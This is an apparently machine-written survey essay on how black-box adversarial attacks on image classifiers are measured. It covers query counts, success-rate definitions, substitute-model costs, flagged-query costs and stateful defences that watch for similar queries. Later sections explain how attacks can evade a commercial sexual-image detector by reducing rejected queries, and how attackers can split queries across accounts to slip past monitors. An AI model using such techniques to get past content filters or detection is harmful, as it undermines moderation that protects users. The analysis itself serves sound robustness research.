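No published experiment appears to run GenAttack, Pointwise and JSMA on the same discrete data. Bu and colleagues ran GenAttack and JSMA on photographs with whole-number pixel values, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* ran JSMA and Pointwise on ordinary images of digits and small photographs. Balkanski and colleagues used black-and-white images but tested neither GenAttack nor JSMA.

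The closest test of JSMA without access to the model's weights is in *Sparse-RS*, which used a simplified version of the attack. That version estimated gradients along random directions instead of changing one pixel at a time, so its query counts can't be used for the missing entry in the table.

### What a median leaves out

Alzantot and colleagues compute their median query count over successful attacks only. This makes no difference on MNIST, where GenAttack always succeeded, but such a median can be misleading when an attack often fails.

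Suppose two attacks try the same ten images, with at most 1,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on five images, after 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 queries, and fails on the other five. Attack B succeeds on nine images, after 300, 350, 400, 450, 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900 queries, and fails on one.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Median queries, successes only | 200 | 500 |
| Images fooled within 250 queries | 4 | 0 |
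| Images fooled within 1,000 queries | 5 | 9 |
| Total queries, including failures | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total queries per fooled image | 1,200 | 667 |

Attack A has the lower median query count but fools four fewer images within the full budget. Its median excludes the hard images it fails on. Attack B fools most of those images, which raises its median. A is still the better choice for an attacker with only 250 queries per image.

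A plot of success rate against query count shows all of this at once. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) includes such plots for up to 10,000 queries and also reports the average query count over successful attacks only.

The ranking of real attacks can also change with the budget. *Superpixel Attack* compared a new attack with four older ones on 19 ImageNet networks, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. After 100 iterations, SignHunter, which changes an image in ever smaller strips, had the highest success rate of the older attacks on every network. On one ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, SignHunter's rate was 50.9% and Square Attack's was 49.1%. After 1,000 iterations, SignHunter's rate was 52.5% and Square Attack's was 56.6%.

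These success rates are shares of all test images, so they also count those that the network got wrong before any attack.

### Goals, distances and stopping points

The attacker's goal can affect the query count more than the choice of attack does. Mahmood and Rathbun list results for two score-based attacks, TREMBA and P-RGF, on the same type of ImageNet network with an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

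| Attack | Untargeted success rate | Untargeted average queries | Targeted success rate | Targeted average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 100% | 27 | 99.44% | 443 |
| P-RGF | 100% | 328 | 98.05% | 5,498 |

TREMBA and P-RGF both needed about 16 times as many queries when they had to produce a specific wrong class instead of any wrong class. A targeted TREMBA attack therefore takes more queries than an untargeted P-RGF attack, although TREMBA takes far fewer when both have the same goal.

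Query counts also depend on the distance limit and the target network. On Inception-v3, untargeted Square Attack averaged 197 queries with a 99.7% success rate under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and 1,100 queries with a 92.2% success rate under an L2 limit of 5. On ResNet-50, it averaged 73 queries under the same L-infinity limit.

Some attacks stop as soon as they fool the classifier, while others keep querying to make the change to the input smaller. This difference partly explains GenAttack's lower query count compared with ZOO. For attacks that continue, a fairer count is the number of queries they need to get within a set distance of the original input.

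Pointwise also keeps querying after it finds an adversarial image, and researchers usually report its result as the number of pixels changed. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) calls Pointwise's median of 9 pixels on an undefended MNIST network comparable to the mean of 8.5 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box L0 attack. That comparison mixes a median with a mean, and the figures come from different experiments. Pixel counts also don't measure how many queries Pointwise needed.

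### The cost of a substitute model

TREMBA and P-RGF both use a substitute model to guide their search, and their query counts leave out the data and computing time needed to obtain one. If the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers, it requires queries too. With $T$ training queries, $n$ inputs to attack and $q$ further queries per input, the average is

$$\frac{T}{n} + q$$

If a substitute takes 2,000 queries to train, training adds 2,000 queries to an attack on one image but only 20 per image to an attack on a hundred. Readers can't tell these two cases apart when a paper reports only $q$.

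Some papers compare a new attack that uses substitute models with an older one that doesn't. Suya and colleagues found that this difference can decide which attack appears better. When they gave one such older attack substitute models as well, the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better.

They also argue for comparing attacks by running time. Studies of transfer attacks often give every method the same number of steps on the substitute, but some methods take longer per step. Given equal time, the faster methods can run more steps, and some then succeed more often.

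### Two frameworks and some practical rules

Mahmood and Rathbun propose checking what each paper counts as a success. In their strictest definition, the success rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{|\{x \in X : C(x') \ne y,\ q_x \le q,\ D(x,x') \le \epsilon\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of correctly classified inputs, $C(x')$ is the label of the altered input, and $q_x$ is the number of queries the attack used on $x$. An attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label within $q$ queries and within distance $\epsilon$. Many papers drop one or two of these conditions, so the survey gives each attack a "threat vector" $[w_c, w_q, w_\epsilon]$, with 1 for each condition that applies and 0 for each that doesn't.

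Their example compares Square Attack's 92.2% success rate under an L2 limit with 100% for ZO-ADMM, though their results table gives ZO-ADMM 98%. ZO-ADMM's higher rate doesn't show that it is stronger, because its vector is $[1,0,0]$, meaning any wrong label counts as a success however large the change, while Square Attack's vector is $[1,0,1]$, which includes the limit.

Under the same scheme, GenAttack's MNIST result is $[1,1,1]$ and SCAR's is $[1,0,1]$. An ordinary Pointwise run is $[1,0,0]$, but it becomes $[1,0,1]$ with the limit on flips that Balkanski and colleagues added.

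Matching vectors alone don't make a comparison fair, because they show only whether a limit exists. Square Attack has the vector $[1,0,1]$ in both Inception-v3 tests above, but its query counts differ by more than a factor of five.

Suya and colleagues instead classify 164 attacks by what the attacker has. Their four axes are:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
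- whether each answer contains a label, the top few scores or all scores;
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data;
- how much of this data the attacker has.

The taxonomy also distinguishes attacks by their access to ready-made models. GenAttack, SCAR and JSMA with measured derivatives belong to the same category because all three use queries and full scores and need no other data. Pointwise differs from them only in using labels instead of scores. JSMA on a substitute also needs some starting data. The original JSMA falls outside the taxonomy because it uses the classifier's weights.

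Together, the two frameworks suggest how to run the missing experiment on black-and-white digits:

- Attack the same correctly classified digits on the same network, accepting any wrong class.
- Allow every attack the same number of flips, for example 7 and then 15. For Pointwise, record the query at which its image first comes within the limit.
- Count every query, including those for repeated runs and for training a substitute.
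- Plot the success rate against the number of queries, with separate curves for attackers who see scores and those who see only labels.

GenAttack would need mutations that flip pixels and a limit on how many it flips, so the experiment would test a new version of the attack. Zhou and colleagues (2026) already followed part of this plan when they compared Pointwise, SparseEvo and RLGPA with equal query budgets.

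### When some queries cost more than others

Even a fair count treats all queries as equal. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that filter out malware or banned images. An accepted upload costs the sender almost nothing, while a rejected one can lead to a suspended account. They call rejected queries "flagged" and define the total cost as

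$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They measured both counts for label-only attacks on an ImageNet network and treated each image's original class as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255.

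| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. The attacks with fewer total queries here also had fewer flagged ones, so the usual count of total queries would have ranked them correctly within each distance. The ranking can change once attackers deliberately trade flagged queries for unflagged ones.

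Many of these attacks use binary search between an accepted image and a rejected one to find where the label changes, and about half of the points they test fall on the rejected side. Debenedetti and colleagues instead search in small steps from the accepted side, which crosses the boundary only once but takes more queries. They compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to drop.

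Debenedetti and colleagues tested this change to RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. To reach a median L-infinity distance of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified attack needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under the cost formula, the modified attack is cheaper if a flag adds more than about 0.9 times the basic cost of a query. They estimate from published moderation rules that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. This is an informed guess, and the detector they tested charged the same for every query.

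The trade-off is much worse for attacks that minimise L2 distance. The modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries on ImageNet by a factor of 1.56 but increased unflagged queries about 1,400-fold, to over a million. Based on the figures in the table, the modification helps only if a flagged query is more than 3,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, reply that a million accepted queries also use up an attacker's resources. They consider a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. A modified attack with 100 flagged queries would lose 10 accounts to suspension, but its million accepted queries would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one at each daily limit instead of waiting. The criticism applies more to the experiments of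 Debenedetti and colleagues, who often set the basic cost $c_0$ to zero, than to the formula, which includes it.

If a flagged query counts as $c$ accepted ones, the method of Salmani and colleagues tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the accepted end of the remaining interval. This is binary search when $c = 1$ and approaches the search in small steps as $c$ grows. At $c = 1{,}000$, the weighted query total for binary search was about 2.5 times that of their method. They also changed how attacks estimate gradients, and report improvements of up to 40% in some settings for complete attacks.

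Counting flagged queries would also change the comparison between Pointwise and the score-based methods. GenAttack, SCAR and JSMA with measured derivatives all start from the original image, so in an attempt to evade a filter, nearly every query before the first success would be flagged. Pointwise mostly modifies images that already have a wrong label. In the calculated case with the fewest queries for the plain MNIST network, its resetting stage takes 56 queries, of which only the 22 failed resets return the original label. The noise stage adds flagged queries until the label first changes.

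An attack that relies entirely on a ready-made substitute sends no flagged queries before its final attempt. An attack that trains a substitute on the target's answers does send them, because the training set has to include some inputs that the target rejects. Debenedetti and colleagues mention these flagged queries but do not count them.

### Defences that watch for similar queries

A service can also look for patterns across queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner observe in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that most defences judge each input separately, although a remote service can store a user's earlier queries. A "stateful" defence compares each new query with earlier ones and reacts when too many are nearly the same, so it can detect an attack even when the classifier accepts every image.

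Attacks on black-and-white images look especially exposed to this, because an ordinary user would rarely send a thousand nearly identical images. SCAR's queries differ from each other by only a pixel or two when it tests the pixels around an edge, and so do Pointwise's during the resetting stage.

With a strict similarity rule, these defences can raise false alarms when people upload several photos of the same scene, but a loose rule misses attacks. Attackers can divide their queries among accounts, which weakens any monitor that keeps a separate history for each user. Attacks designed to evade a monitor have got past several published defences. A transfer attack that sends no queries before its final attempt leaves no sequence of queries to detect.

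Debenedetti and colleagues leave this kind of monitoring out of their cost measure, so an attack with few flagged queries may still be easy to detect. Their modified HopSkipJump makes over a million accepted queries for one image, which would give a monitor far more queries to compare than the original attack would. The original papers on GenAttack, Pointwise, JSMA and SCAR don't report how many queries an attack can send before a monitor reacts, which is the count that matters against a monitored service.
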